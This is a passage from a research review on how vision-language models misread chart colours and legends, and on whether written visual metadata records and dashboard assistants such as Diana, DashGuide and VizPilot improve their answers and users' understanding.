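A model can hold the right information and still not use it. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues, 2025) examined the internal workings of three open-weight models as they read scatter plots. Every point had its own combination of colour and shape, such as a red square, and the models had to give its coordinates. When LLaMA-3.2 was asked to list the coordinates of all the points, its accuracy fell from 91 percent on the simplest plots to 20 percent on crowded ones.

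The researchers then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that recover a fact from a model's internal numbers. The probes recovered the position of a named object from the vision encoder with 100 percent accuracy, even for models that often answered incorrectly. They were less accurate in the language part of the models, and their accuracy dropped sharply for LLaVA-OneVision. The researchers conclude that much of the difficulty arises when information passes from the vision encoder to the language model.

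A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model can use it. The plots also had no legends, because the prompt told the models which colours and shapes to expect. The task was therefore like finding the blue bar above week 4, and did not require learning from a legend that blue represents the class.

If the hand-off is a weak point for legends too, a written legend has an advantage, because text reaches the language model without going through the vision encoder. A model that has been told "blue is the class median" no longer needs to read the on-screen legend, though the stronger models already do best at that stage. It still has to find the blue bar, and the bars still have to go through the encoder.

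Dong and Crisan studied how models weigh the text in a chart against its marks. They made heat maps of the image by multiplying each attention weight by a gradient, which measures how much the model's output depends on that weight. The brightest areas contributed most to the answer. They compared four small open-weight models on questions such as "What is the average internet speed in Japan?"

All four models linked the words "speed" and "Japan" in the question to the same words on the chart. Only ChartGemma, which its developers had trained on questions about charts, also gave much weight to Japan's bar, and only ChartGemma answered correctly. LLaVA-1.5 seems to have answered from general knowledge instead of the chart. Dong and Crisan also compared ChartGemma's heat maps with sketches in which people had marked what they used to answer the same questions. The people used the legend more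 consistently than ChartGemma did.

A model could focus on the right part of a chart and still answer wrongly. When asked which city's metro had the most stations, ChartGemma gave most weight to the correct circle, Shanghai, but answered "Beijing". The heat maps are at most suggestive, because each layer of a model and each word of the question produces a different one, and the researchers had to choose which to compare. The models were also small, with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

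Popular tests give developers little reason to correct models' over-reliance on text. For *EncQA*, a researcher reviewed the 1,250 human-written test questions in ChartQA, long the most widely used test of chart reading, and found that 81 percent could be answered from the text printed on the chart. A model can therefore score well on such a test with little skill at decoding the marks.

A model can also make errors while composing its answer. Duan and colleagues give an example in which Claude Sonnet 4 had to count the Asian countries with slower internet than South Korea. It estimated South Korea's speed at 14.5 megabits per second, then listed China and Vietnam as slower, though it had put both at 16.8. It answered 11, but the correct number was 8. On the course dashboard, a model would make the same kind of error if it noted that blue is the class and then reported the height of the orange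 bar.

### Seeing the colours and being told them

*Representing Charts as Text for Language Models* (Bursztyn, Hoffswell and colleagues, 2024) compared models that had to see a chart's colours with a model that had learned them from text. It used 359 bar charts, each with a Vega-Lite specification and about four colours. Each model received a question and its correct answer, and had to explain the answer by naming the colour and size of the bar that showed it. For example, if the question was which state had the most people aged 18 to 24, and the answer was California, the explanation had to mention the largest orange bar. Since the model already had the answer, the main difficulty was connecting the category with its colour.

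| Model | What it had to work from | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with vision | Image of the chart | 63.01% |
| Pix2Struct, trained on the task | Image of the chart | 12.26% |
| T5-Large, trained on the task | Colour meanings learned as text | 99.02% |

Pix2Struct, a small image model, learned a shortcut and wrote "blue" in 44 percent of its explanations. GPT-4's errors were more informative. In 79 percent of them, or about 29 of every 100 explanations, it confused colours in adjacent rows of the legend.

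One of the charts showed train services by local district, with blue bars for Brentwood. GPT-4 wrote that it had found the answer by "identifying the Brentwood bar (orange) and comparing its height across different services". Orange was the next colour down in the legend. GPT-4 made eight errors in 24 questions about this chart, and each time it named the colour one row below the correct one.

Another possible explanation for some of these errors is that GPT-4 found the right bar but used a different name for its colour. Five of the eight involved a blue-green that Bursztyn and colleagues call cyan and GPT-4 called green. In charts with four colours, which included cyan but not green, GPT-4 answered "green" to all 16 questions whose answer was cyan. It cannot have taken that colour from a neighbouring row, because there was no green row.

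This could account for a large share of the errors. GPT-4 got about 196 of the 530 questions in the error analysis wrong. Cyan was the correct colour for 75 of the 530, and GPT-4 almost never used that word or a similar one, so more than a third of its errors involved cyan. A reader would probably understand what GPT-4 meant by "the green bar" if the chart had no green bars, but would look at the wrong category if it had both colours.

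The text-only model, T5-Large, got nearly everything right because it had already learned what the colours in the test charts meant. Bursztyn and colleagues first trained it on sentences such as "Orange bars represent 18 to 24 years", which they made from the specifications of all 359 charts, including the ones in the test. They then trained it to write explanations for 90 percent of the charts and tested it on the rest, so it had not seen the test questions before.

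The experiment therefore compares a model that was told what the colours mean with one that had to see it in the image. GPT-4 never received a written legend with the image, and T5 only had to recall which colour went with a category, without finding a bar in a picture. The gap between 63 and 99 percent is thus not an estimate of how much a written legend would improve GPT-4.

T5's near-perfect score also depended on how the questions were phrased. The original questions came from templates and used stiff phrases such as "when age is 18 to 24 years". When people reworded the test questions, for example as "Which state has the most young adults?", accuracy fell to 73.28 percent. The model now had to match "young adults" to the group aged 18 to 24 before it could recall that this group was orange.

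Training T5 further on naturally worded questions recovered much of the lost accuracy. Adding a tenth of the new questions raised accuracy to 81.80 percent, and adding all of them raised it to 88.69 percent. These figures may be somewhat too high, because the new questions came from a version of GPT-3 that the researchers had trained on the test questions and their human rewordings. Some of the test's phrasing could therefore have ended up in T5's training data.

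## What a visual metadata record contains and how it is made

A model that receives the meaning of a colour as text does not have to work it out from a small swatch in a picture. But someone has to write the meaning down first, and there is no standard format for this. *VizPilot* (Gnanavel and Wang, 2026) presents a tool that explains complicated charts to newcomers. It sorts what they need to know into five kinds: layout, data, visual encodings, patterns in the data, and interactions. Diana, the Power BI assistant from the first section, has a help menu whose four headings (Read, Data, Interact and Insight) cover similar topics. Neither list includes what the chart leaves out, and an assistant might invent that missing information.

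### A record for the course dashboard

A short record for the invented course dashboard could look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Chart and purpose | "Weekly study hours". Lets a student compare their own hours with the class median. |
| Axes and units | Horizontal: course weeks 1 to 4. Vertical: hours of study per week, starting at zero. |
| Colours | Orange (#E69F00), left bar of each pair: the student. Blue (#0072B2), right bar: the class median. |
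| Thresholds | None. Nothing on this chart marks a good or bad number of hours. |
| Symbols and outlines | Red outline around a week: the student missed a deadline that week. It does not depend on the hours. |
| Controls | Week filter: hides the weeks that the student has not selected. Pointing at a bar shows its exact hours. |
| Not shown | Weeks after week 4, individual classmates, grades, and the reasons for any change in hours. |

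The title and purpose identify which chart the other entries describe. The same dashboard might have a second chart in which orange stands for late submissions. A model that applied the study-hours legend to that chart would give a fluent answer about study hours instead of late submissions.

The axis entry guards against mistakes of unit and scale. If the vertical axis started at two hours instead of zero, the bar for four hours would be half as tall as the bar for six. A model that judged by height alone might tell the student that they had done half as much work. The axis entry is also a good place for definitions, such as whether the class median includes students who logged no hours.

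The colour entry is meant to prevent the swap in which the model reports "weeks 2 and 4" as "weeks 1 and 3". Adding each bar's position gives the model a second way to find the right bar.

A threshold entry needs a value, a direction and a meaning. If a dashed line at five hours marked the recommended minimum, the entry would have to specify whether exactly five hours was enough. The direction can't be inferred from colour, because green can mean above target on a sales chart and below budget on a spending chart. The course dashboard has no threshold, but an entry saying so is still useful, because a model might otherwise mistake the red outline for one.

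The entry for the outline supplies the one meaning that the on-screen legend leaves out.

The controls entry describes what each control does, which prevents the chatbot from inventing instructions. When Gnanavel and Wang gave their tool a chart without the code behind its interactions, it assumed the usual behaviour of such charts, such as responding when the user points at a mark. A dashboard assistant could similarly tell a student to click on something that does nothing. The entry does not include each control's current setting.

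The last field is meant to prevent fabricated readings, such as hours for week 5, and wrong inferences, such as the claim that the missed deadline caused the drop in week 4. It can never be complete, so the designer has to guess which missing facts users are most likely to ask about.

The record contains no trends, although *VizPilot* and Diana both have a place for them. A trend such as "the student's hours are falling" can go out of date when the data changes, and the model can work it out from the chart or the values.

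When a student asks "What does the red outline mean?", the dashboard's software sends the model its general instructions, the record and the question, perhaps with a screenshot. The words "red outline" appear in both the question and the record, so the model can match them as text without identifying any colour in an image. It then rephrases the entry for the student: "It marks a week in which you missed a deadline." The entry's second sentence rules out the guess that the outline means "low hours". A text-only assistant can do this as well as a multimodal one.

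If the student then asks "Which week has it?", the answer (week 3) is not in the record, which only explains what the outline means wherever it appears. A multimodal model would have to find the outline in the screenshot, and a text-only assistant would need the deadline data.

### Writing the record by hand or taking it from the software

The designer of the course dashboard knows what the red outline means and is therefore the best source for that entry, but writing it takes work. Hoque and Sultanum (2025), in *DashGuide*, interviewed nine professional dashboard makers and found that time and effort were the biggest obstacles to writing good guidance for users. According to Microsoft's *Copilot in Power BI integration*, preparing the data behind a report for its assistant also takes significant effort, including giving fields consistent names and descriptions, and neglecting this can make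 answers less accurate.

Software can fill in many of the fields automatically, because it needs the same information to draw the chart. *VizTA* (2025) describes a web tool in which an expert uploads data and sets up a chart. The tool uses those settings to build the opening prompt for the chart's chatbot. *VizAbility* (2023), a chatbot for making charts more accessible, extracts each mark's colour as a hex code, the six-character code used on web pages, and converts it to a name so that a user's "blue" can match the "steelblue" on a map.

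DashGuide produces guided tours of Tableau dashboards, in which short explanations appear one after another over the dashboard. It has no chat. Through Tableau's programming interface, it collects the position, encodings and marks of each chart, along with the text, images and controls on the screen. It stores all this in a file in JSON, a text format of labelled fields, and gives GPT-4 the whole file in its first prompt. The tour's author then demonstrates the dashboard by clicking through it. A second prompt gives GPT-4 the recorded clicks and the goal of the tour, such as explaining the encodings, and GPT-4 writes a title and a short description for each step. The author can edit or regenerate any title or description.

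Twelve dashboard creators tried DashGuide on two dashboards each, and left about 72 percent of the tour steps as GPT-4 had written them. This suggests they found the text acceptable, but they had at most eight minutes per tour and may have missed errors. Hoque and Sultanum did not test the tours on the people who would use them.

Their work also shows what extraction misses. Internal labels from the Tableau files appeared in the explanations, and one participant objected that "what we name our worksheets probably isn't relevant to users". Explanations of where the data came from were a bigger problem. Public Tableau dashboards hide much of that information for security reasons, and GPT-4 filled the gaps with incorrect descriptions, so the researchers removed that type of tour. Participants asked for it anyway, and one said that colleagues constantly want to know the numerator and denominator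 behind a percentage. A designer would have to supply such facts by hand.

On the course dashboard, extraction would probably get the axes and the two fill colours right. It would also find a red outline tied to "deadline_missed" or, less helpfully, "flag_2". It therefore seems sensible for software to extract the colours and axes, and for the designer to add what the colours and outlines mean and what the dashboard leaves out.

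### Drafting the record with a vision model

Some displays, such as the globe videos of Mena and colleagues, have no specification to extract from. A vision model produced the record for those videos. *VizPilot* handles an intermediate case, charts drawn on web pages as SVG. The code for an SVG drawing lists every shape and its colour but often not what the shape stands for. The tool gives GPT-5 this code, an image of the chart, a brief description by the developer and, if available, the code that controls the interactions. GPT-5 divides the display into components, works out what each one means, and writes one-sentence explanations. It then links each explanation to the shapes it describes.

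Gnanavel and Wang compared different inputs to a model on four displays. With only the SVG code, the model called one set of marks "tan blocks" because the link between their colour and their category, "Payable Functions", was visible only in the image. With only the image, the model recognised patterns but referred to things like a "wide pink band", which the software could not match to specific shapes. Providing both the SVG code and the image solved these problems, but the model still guessed at the interactions until it received their code.

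The tool automatically checks that the shapes in each link exist, belong to the right component and lie in the right part of the screen. If a link fails, the model has to produce another. These checks cannot detect a false explanation attached to the right shape, such as "red outline: low hours". The developer has to catch such errors when reviewing the text before publishing it.

On 18 displays, 83 to 94 percent of components passed every test, depending on how the display combined its charts. Three language models did most of the judging, and the researchers reviewed five displays themselves. The tests covered the division into components, the links, and whether each explanation kept to one topic and one component. The researchers did not separately score whether each explanation was true, so the figures are a poor guide to how many entries a developer would need to correct.

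A model's draft needs close checking. In tests by Bansal and colleagues, models judged colours and legend positions badly when filling in JSON templates from charts, a task much like drafting a record. Colours were harder to extract from complex charts, such as radar charts and charts with several axes, than from bar and line charts. Two models built specifically for charts could not produce the JSON format at all.

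The same researchers also had models write out a chart's data as a table and then use the table to answer questions. Compared with answering directly, the models did better with an accurate table and worse with a poor one. The experiment tested data values, not legends, but a drafted legend could well have the same effect, so an unchecked draft might be worse than no record.

### Diana and its user study

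Diana combines extraction with descriptions written by the dashboard's author, and turns the extracted layout into a map of the screen. A user can draw a loop around part of a chart, and Diana uses the map to identify what is inside the loop, such as an axis or a legend. It then sends the language model the user's question and the metadata for that chart. The answer can include links that highlight the relevant part of the dashboard.

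Dhanoa and colleagues tested Diana with twelve people from several university departments. Each person attempted ten tasks on a sales dashboard, such as finding how much revenue the company had lost in Australia. All twelve had a written guide to the dashboard, three and a half pages long, and six could also use Diana by typing, speaking or pointing.

The six people with Diana left one of 60 tasks unsolved. Those with only the guide left five unsolved and answered ten incorrectly. They often added up values by hand because they did not know that Power BI would add them if they selected several marks.

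With so few people, individuals affected the result a great deal, and one person gave five of the ten wrong answers. The group with Diana also had slightly more experience of dashboards. More importantly, the study compared Diana with a paper guide rather than with an assistant that lacked metadata, and it counted the participants' mistakes rather than Diana's. It is therefore evidence that an assistant of this kind can help people use a dashboard, but it provides little evidence of how much the metadata reduced misreadings.

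Some of the difficulties do relate to the record. One task used the abbreviation "EMEA" (Europe, the Middle East and Africa). Diana's chat told one participant how to select the region but did not explain the term. Its voice mode explained it when he asked again. An entry for abbreviations would have removed the uncertainty. The participant who left a task unsolved needed to select several points on a map, and Diana's instructions did not explain how. A fuller entry on controls might have helped, though the researchers blame the wording of Diana's prompt.

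Dhanoa and colleagues revised the prompts repeatedly and report that this greatly reduced hallucinations. Problems remained when participants marked a region and then asked about it in their own words.

### Sending the whole record or only part of it

DashGuide sends its whole file at the start, while Diana sends only the metadata it selects as relevant. Providers charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. The record for the course chart is roughly 200 tokens, so the full record for a dashboard of twelve such charts would be about 2,400. Over 50 questions, that adds up to 120,000 tokens, compared with 10,000 if the software sends only one chart's record each time.

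A concise record is therefore short enough to send in most cases, but the raw material behind it may not be. *VizAbility* kept its data in a separate file because of prompt length limits, and Gnanavel and Wang warn that the code for large SVG drawings may still exceed what a model can accept. Sending everything also risks confusion between charts. If orange has three meanings on one dashboard, the model receives all three and has to select the one that applies.

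Retrieval avoids much of that confusion if the software picks the right entry. However, a question such as "What does the red outline mean?" does not name a chart. If a red outline elsewhere on the dashboard marks the user's current selection, a search could return that entry, and the model could not tell that another existed. If the search returns nothing, the model has to guess. Diana's loop is one solution, because the user points to the chart, but the remaining problems with marked regions show that pointing does not always work. For a small dashboard, sending every entry with clear chart titles is probably safer. For a large one, the software could always send the legend of the chart in view and retrieve the rest.

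According to Microsoft's *Understand what AI needs from your data*, Copilot retrieves the names, synonyms and descriptions of data fields before each answer, and guesses when these are missing or poor. These entries describe the data more than how it is displayed. Authors can also hide pages and charts they do not want Copilot to use in its summaries.

Other products may send no such record. According to *Explain charts with AI*, a page from the analytics software company Sigma, its "Explain this chart" feature sends the underlying data and an image of the chart to the customer's AI provider. The page mentions no separate record of colours or symbols. With the course chart, the model could read the two bar colours from the on-screen legend and check the bars' heights against the data. It could explain the red outline only if the data included a clearly named column for missed deadlines.

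### Wrong, outdated and ambiguous entries

A wrong entry in the record can mislead everyone who asks about that colour, whereas a model that occasionally misreads a legend misleads only some users. If the designer of the course dashboard accidentally swaps the meanings of orange and blue, a text-only assistant cannot detect the error. A multimodal model could check the record against the on-screen legend, but it may not.

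Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, tested what models do when text contradicts an image. They took 1,000 questions about documents, including charts and tables, and added a description that supported a wrong answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Image only | With misleading text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 87.0 | 84.6 |
| GPT-4o | 85.0 | 73.6 |
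| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90.5 | 57.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 53.6 | 10.0 |

The prompt had warned the models that the text might contain errors. On questions about everyday images, telling Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the image instead of the text lowered its preference for the text only from 16.8 to 14.2 percent. Models relied on the text more when it came before the image, as a dashboard's record may well do. However, the misleading descriptions contained everything needed for a wrong answer, whereas a wrong legend entry corrupts only one step of the reading. The models tested are also old by now.

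More recent work has found no general preference for text. Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026), in *Which Source Wins?*, paired 229 charts with written reports that supported a different answer, and made either the chart or the report progressively harder to read. For six small open-weight models, they measured the preference for the report's answer as

m = (1/|a_T|) log p(a_T) − (1/|a_I|) log p(a_I).

Here p(a_T) is the probability the model gives to the report's answer, and p(a_I) is the probability it gives to the chart's answer. Dividing by the number of tokens in each answer, |a_T| or |a_I|, makes long and short answers more comparable. A positive m means the model favours the report's answer. Suppose both answers are one token long, and the model gives the report's answer a probability of 0.2 and the chart's 0.6. Then m is −1.1. If blurring the chart changes both probabilities to 0.4, m rises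 to zero, a shift of 1.1 towards the report's answer.

All six small models shifted more when the chart became unreadable than when the report did, and the answers of GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash showed the same pattern. But when one arithmetic problem was shown as an image and a different one as text, five of the six small models reacted more to damaged text. So the source a model relies on depends on the task as well as the model. On a dashboard, a blurred or heavily compressed screenshot may make the model depend more on the record, which helps unless the record is wrong and misleads the model. The experiment's prompt described the sources as conflicting and gave neither priority, while a dashboard's prompt would normally present the record as correct.

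A model can answer correctly without comparing the image with its accompanying text. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) tested models on images with wrong captions, and most systematic failures came from trusting the caption. But the models that answered correctly often did so by ignoring the caption, and a model that does this could also ignore a correct metadata record.

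A correct record can become wrong after a redesign. If the designer later makes the class median orange and forgets to update the record, the effect is the same as if the entry had been wrong from the start. Upkeep was a common complaint among the dashboard creators Hoque and Sultanum interviewed. One had to redo explanatory overlays in a separate design program after every change. In the later trial of DashGuide, six of the twelve participants asked whether it could handle updated data, and one suggested automatic alerts.

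Extraction reduces the problem because software can rebuild the colours and axes each time the designer publishes a new version. It cannot update meanings that the designer typed in, but it could compare the old and new specifications and flag entries for the designer to review when their colour, field or symbol has changed. *VizPilot* checks that a linked shape still exists, which would catch a deleted outline but not one that now stands for something else.

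Colour names cause problems even when the entry is correct and current. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested five models on 957 colour samples. GLM4.1V called a wide range of blues "blue", while Qwen2.5 distinguished light and dark blue, and people used a richer set of names. If a record lists "navy", "azure" and "steel blue" as three categories, a model that calls all three "blue" cannot tell which entry applies. A user may also ask about "the blue line" when there are three. The models' training favoured English and Chinese among the nine languages tested, so colour names on a dashboard in another language may be less reliable.

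Hex codes specify colours exactly for software, but the model cannot judge an exact shade from a screenshot. The record for the course dashboard therefore gives each bar's hex code, everyday colour name and position. If a student asks about "the yellow bars", the assistant can reply that the left bar of each pair, which the legend shows in orange, is the student's own.

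## Trials of assistants given written descriptions of the display

Mena and colleagues have come closest to testing whether a written description makes a model's answers about a display more accurate. They asked GPT-4o 125 questions about animated globes, using three kinds of background text. Its answers were most accurate when the text was a structured file covering the display's subject, visual cues and colour codes. Researchers studying student dashboards have mostly measured other things, such as how well people understand charts after using a chatbot. None of these experiments added or removed the legend on its own, so it is unclear how much of any benefit came from the legend.

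### Making the file for a globe display

The globes come from Science On a Sphere, a collection of animated maps from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). Each video's text description mainly explains what the data are for and how scientists collected them, and it may leave out what a colour means.

When someone adds a display to the system, software takes two frames from the video and sends them to OpenAI's vision model, with an instruction to identify every visual cue, colour pattern and encoding. Two frames are usually enough, because the things on these maps move or change size but seldom appear or vanish. But two frames could miss whole stages of the 2011 Pacific tsunami video, in which the wave starts at one point near Japan and crosses the ocean over about 41 hours.

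The vision model generally describes the colours and their positions correctly but does not explain what they mean. The software adds the vision model's output to NOAA's description, and GPT-4o turns the combined text into a file with fields such as "Visual Cues", "Color Encoding" and "Key Points". GPT-4o can assign a meaning to a colour at this step. If the course dashboard were processed in the same way, the vision model might report a red outline around the third pair of bars, while the designer might write only that the chart marks missed deadlines. GPT-4o would then have to infer that the red outline marks a missed deadline.

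When a visitor asks a question, the software sends GPT-4o the file, up to 20 earlier exchanges and the question. GPT-4o can accept images, but this system sends it only text.

### The comparison

Seventeen people each used the system on a laptop for 20 minutes. Mena and colleagues did not suggest questions, but they encouraged people to ask about wider topics as well as the display. The researchers then asked GPT-4o the same questions, in the same order, with two other kinds of background text. For the course dashboard, the three conditions would look roughly like this.

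| Condition | Text that GPT-4o would receive |
|---|---|
| Description only | Compares a student's weekly study hours with the class median and marks missed deadlines. |
| Description and extracted features | The same sentence, then: Pairs of bars. Legend: orange, student; blue, class median. Red outline around the third pair. |
| Structured file | Colour encoding: orange bars, the student; blue bars, the class median; red outline, a missed deadline. |

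One experimenter read the descriptions of the displays and the scientific papers behind them, then graded all 375 answers for correctness on a ten-point scale. The three answers to each question were labelled A, B and C in random order, so the grader did not know which condition had produced which answer. The first author did not grade the answers, having used the system so much that he or she might have recognised its style.

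Answers based on the structured file scored significantly higher than answers from either of the other conditions. The differences remained significant after a Bonferroni correction, which reduces the risk of chance findings when a study makes several comparisons. With three comparisons, each p-value had to be below 0.05/3, or about 0.017.

The second result is more surprising, because the description and the extracted features together contained more information than the file. Mena and colleagues conclude that a model works better with short, organised text than with long prose. Another possible explanation is that it helps to have the colour and its meaning side by side. In the second row of the table, nothing connects the red outline with missed deadlines, so GPT-4o has to make the connection again for every question. With the structured file, it makes the connection once, in advance.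 If this explanation is right, a plain sentence that put the colour and its meaning together might work as well as a JSON file.

### The sea turtles

One display shows how loggerhead sea turtles moved around the Pacific between 1997 and 2006. Each symbol marks one turtle, and the symbol's size shows the turtle's relative length. The background colours show sea surface temperature. A green and yellow band marks water of 18.5 to 19 °C, the temperature the turtles prefer.

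The three conditions gave different answers about this display in a conversation based on a real session from the study:

- With the description only, GPT-4o was vague about the temperatures that the coloured bands stood for.
- With the description and the extracted features, it wrongly stated that the turtles prefer water cooler than 18.5 °C.
- With the structured file, it correctly linked the green and yellow band to 18.5 to 19 °C.

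The wrong answer is a misreading in a broad sense, since it misinterprets a band that is on the screen. But it also contains a biological claim that nobody could read from the picture. A visitor who compared the answer with the globe would see turtles gathered along a green and yellow band and could not tell that the temperature was wrong.

The meaning of the band came from text the researchers found, not from the vision model. NOAA's description of this display is unusually short, so they searched a NOAA fisheries site, where the information about loggerheads was scattered over many pages. They also took some material from a scientific paper, and finally found a site that explained the visual encodings explicitly. They gave this extra text to GPT-4o in all the conditions, so the structured file had no advantage there. The process is less automatic than it first appears, because a person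 has to check whether each description is complete and, if it is not, find the legend elsewhere.

The extra text also led to an error in the file. The scientific paper projected that part of the Atlantic shelf would suit turtles for longer each year. When GPT-4o merged the texts, it placed this change on the "northwestern U.S. shelf", which would be in the Pacific. Mena and colleagues suggest that combining a Pacific display with an Atlantic paper caused the mistake. Anyone who asked how climate change would affect the turtles could therefore get an answer about the wrong ocean. The colour codes in the file were correct, so checking them alone would not have caught the mistake.

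### How much the result can bear

The design favoured the structured file in one respect, because the 17 participants were talking to the version of the system that used it and their later questions were partly reactions to its answers. For example, if the assistant mentioned a green and yellow band, a participant might ask, "Why do they stay in that band?" That question is harder for GPT-4o to answer in a condition where it had not mentioned a band. Using only questions that stand on their own would have avoided this.

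The scores also do not separate kinds of error. An answer might lose four points for being vague, leaving something out or inventing a feature of the map, so a higher average could mean more detail or fewer fabricated readings. Participants could ask about anything, so some of the 125 questions probably needed no visual information. For example, GPT-4o can explain how a tsunami forms from general knowledge, whatever file it is given. Such questions would reduce the difference between the conditions, so the file may have helped more with questions about colours than the overall result suggests.

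One person's grades are weaker evidence than grades from two people working separately, because they don't show how far another expert would have agreed. The 125 questions are also not independent. They came from 17 people, about seven each, and questions from one conversation tend to concern the same display, so a good file for that display would raise several scores together. The researchers used a Mann-Whitney test, which treats all the scores as unrelated and therefore tends to overstate the certainty of clustered results. The test also ignores the fact that each question appeared in all three conditions. Ignoring this usually has the opposite effect, because it makes a test less sensitive.

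Comparing the first two conditions, which differ only in the extracted features, would be the most useful way to learn what written colour codes contribute. Neither of the researchers' two hypotheses about accuracy covered this comparison, because both concerned the structured file. That file differs from the other texts in format, length and what GPT-4o kept, so its higher scores do not show which of these differences mattered.

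GPT-4o is also an old model. A newer one might connect scattered facts more reliably while answering, which would reduce the benefit of connecting them beforehand. Someone would still have to supply any meaning that is in neither the picture nor the text.

Participants rated the system 83.75 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire on which the average across more than 2,000 surveys was about 70. They had no other version to compare it with, and most visitors could not have known whether an answer about sea temperatures was right. *Enabling Visually Aware Conversational Data Visualization Through LLM Augmentation* (Mena, Kouyoumdjian and colleagues, 2025), a later conference poster, presents the same method and appears to draw on the same user study, so it adds no independent confirmation.

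### What students learned from chatbots with written explanations

Yan, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Generative AI Agents and Scaffolding on Enhancing Students’ Comprehension*, tested whether an assistant's answers help the person who asks, in a randomised trial with 117 students. The trial used the three displays from the hospital simulation described earlier, in which nursing students look after four patients. They include a bar chart of how the nurses divided their time and a network diagram of who talked to whom.

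The third display, a map of the ward, is the hardest to read without an explanation. The position of each hexagon shows where a nurse was, the strength of its colour shows how much the nurse spoke there, and separate labels give the place and value of each nurse's highest heart rate. A reader who knew only that each colour stood for a nurse could easily think a strong colour meant the nurse had spent a long time there.

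The chatbots worked as described earlier, with GPT-4o and a searchable database. The database included detailed explanations of the charts' components, which the researchers took from the course's design documents and from published papers about the displays. To find the relevant passages, software turned each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and did the same with the student's question. It then compared the two lists, q for the question and e for the passage, by their cosine similarity:

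cos(q, e) = (q · e) / (|q| |e|)

The result is close to 1 when the two lists point in nearly the same direction. For example, if each list has only two numbers, a question at (1, 2) has a similarity of 0.99 to a passage at (2, 3) and 0.14 to a passage at (3, −1), so the software would retrieve the first passage. This measures whether a passage is about the same thing as the question, not whether the passage is true.

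The database was partly predefined, but it also took in new information from the students' conversations. If a chatbot misread the ward map and the error went into the database, a later search could return it alongside the experts' written explanations. A designer who wants a reliable record would do better to store conversations separately.

Yan and colleagues assigned the students at random to three kinds of help:

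- A passive chatbot answered questions but never started a conversation.
- A proactive chatbot also led the student through each chart with questions that educators and researchers had written. For the network diagram, it might ask about the thickness of the lines and, once the student had understood that, about their direction.
- A data story had no chatbot. Researchers added explanatory titles, notes and highlighting to the charts themselves.

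Each student did three rounds, each with new data in the same three types of chart. In each round they wrote 100 to 150 words about how the nurses had managed, then answered six multiple-choice questions without any help. They had the chatbot or the data story only while writing in the second round. The table gives the median number of correct answers. The effect sizes are rank-biserial correlations, which are near 1 when almost all the change is in one direction and near 0 when rises and falls balance out.

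| Help in round 2 | Students | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Effect, round 1 to 2 | Effect, round 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data story | 36 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Passive chatbot | 41 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Proactive chatbot | 40 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Every group improved, and the differences between the groups were not significant in round 2. In round 3, after the help was removed, the proactive group did better than the data story group (effect size 0.30) and the passive chatbot group (0.31). Yan and colleagues class these effects as medium. The test statistics imply that a randomly chosen student from the proactive group would score higher than one from either of the other groups about two times in three, counting ties as half.

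The large effects within each group are harder to interpret because every group had help in round 2. Students had seen the same kinds of chart and forms of question in round 1, so some of the improvement may come from practice. Yan and colleagues argue that practice played little part, since scores did not change significantly overall between rounds 2 and 3. But people often learn most from their first attempt at an unfamiliar task, and that gain would already show in round 2. The comparison between groups in round 3 avoids this problem because all the groups had the same amount of practice.

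The trial has a more basic limitation as a test of visual metadata. Both chatbots had the written explanations, so comparing them cannot show what the explanations added. The proactive chatbot's advantage over the passive one came from its guiding questions, or from the longer conversations they led to. The trial also scored the students rather than the chatbots. A student could learn to read the ward map from a chatbot that sometimes misread it, or could ignore a correct explanation.

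Students given the data story, in which researchers wrote explanations directly onto the charts, did about as well as students with the passive chatbot. If a dashboard has only a few charts and people tend to ask the same things about them, improving the on-screen titles and notes may be as effective as adding a chatbot, and it avoids the risk of hallucination. However, the notes have to be rewritten when the data changes, which is laborious on a live dashboard.

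### People who did not ask

A companion study by Jin and colleagues looked at whether people who know more about generative AI benefit more from such chatbots. Of its 81 participants, 41 used the passive chatbot and 40 used the proactive one. The group sizes, median scores and test statistics match those of the trial's two chatbot groups. The participants are apparently the same people, so the improvement the study reports is not a second piece of evidence.

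When Jin and colleagues analysed the conversations, they left out anyone who had sent too few messages. All 40 people in the proactive group remained, but only 27 of the 41 in the passive group did. About a third of the people who could have asked the passive chatbot for an explanation therefore made little or no use of it, and a complete record of colours and symbols does not help them. On the course dashboard, a student who assumes that the red outline means "low hours" has no reason to ask about it, so a chatbot that only answers questions will not correct the assumption.

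The passive group's results include the 14 people who hardly used the chatbot. Its gain therefore partly reflects people who had almost no help, which is another reason to suspect that practice contributed.

To measure knowledge of generative AI, Jin and colleagues used a 20-question test. They then estimated how the improvement between the first two rounds depended on a person's test score, L, and their score in round 1, B. For the passive chatbot, the estimate was

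improvement = 2.16 − 0.36B + 0.19L − 0.05BL,

and for the proactive chatbot the coefficients were

improvement = 3.52 − 0.88B + 0.08L.

Jin and colleagues conclude that knowledge of AI mattered more with the passive chatbot, because its coefficient of 0.19 is larger than the proactive chatbot's 0.08. They suggest that a chatbot that guides its users makes up for some of what they don't know about asking questions. But 0.19 applies only to someone who scored zero in round 1, and the last term of the first equation reduces it by 0.05 for each point of the starting score. For a person who started at 3, the median in both groups, each extra point on the AI test goes with only 0.04 points more improvement, half the figure for the proactive chatbot. The equations therefore support the conclusion only for people who began with a score of about 2 or less, though these numbers are approximate because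 the coefficients are rounded.

People with low scores on the AI test mostly asked the passive chatbot to clarify or rephrase things, while people with high scores more often combined what it told them with what they already knew. A written record should help most with requests for clarification, since many of them will be about what something on the chart means.

### Chatbots and explanations in courses

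The trial's participants were recruited online and had never taken part in the simulation, so the charts showed nothing about them. Students looking at their own results may ask different questions. Uzun, Gauthier and Cukurova (2026), in *What Students Ask, How a Generative AI Assistant Responds*, studied students' real conversations over a ten-week semester with an assistant built into a learning dashboard.

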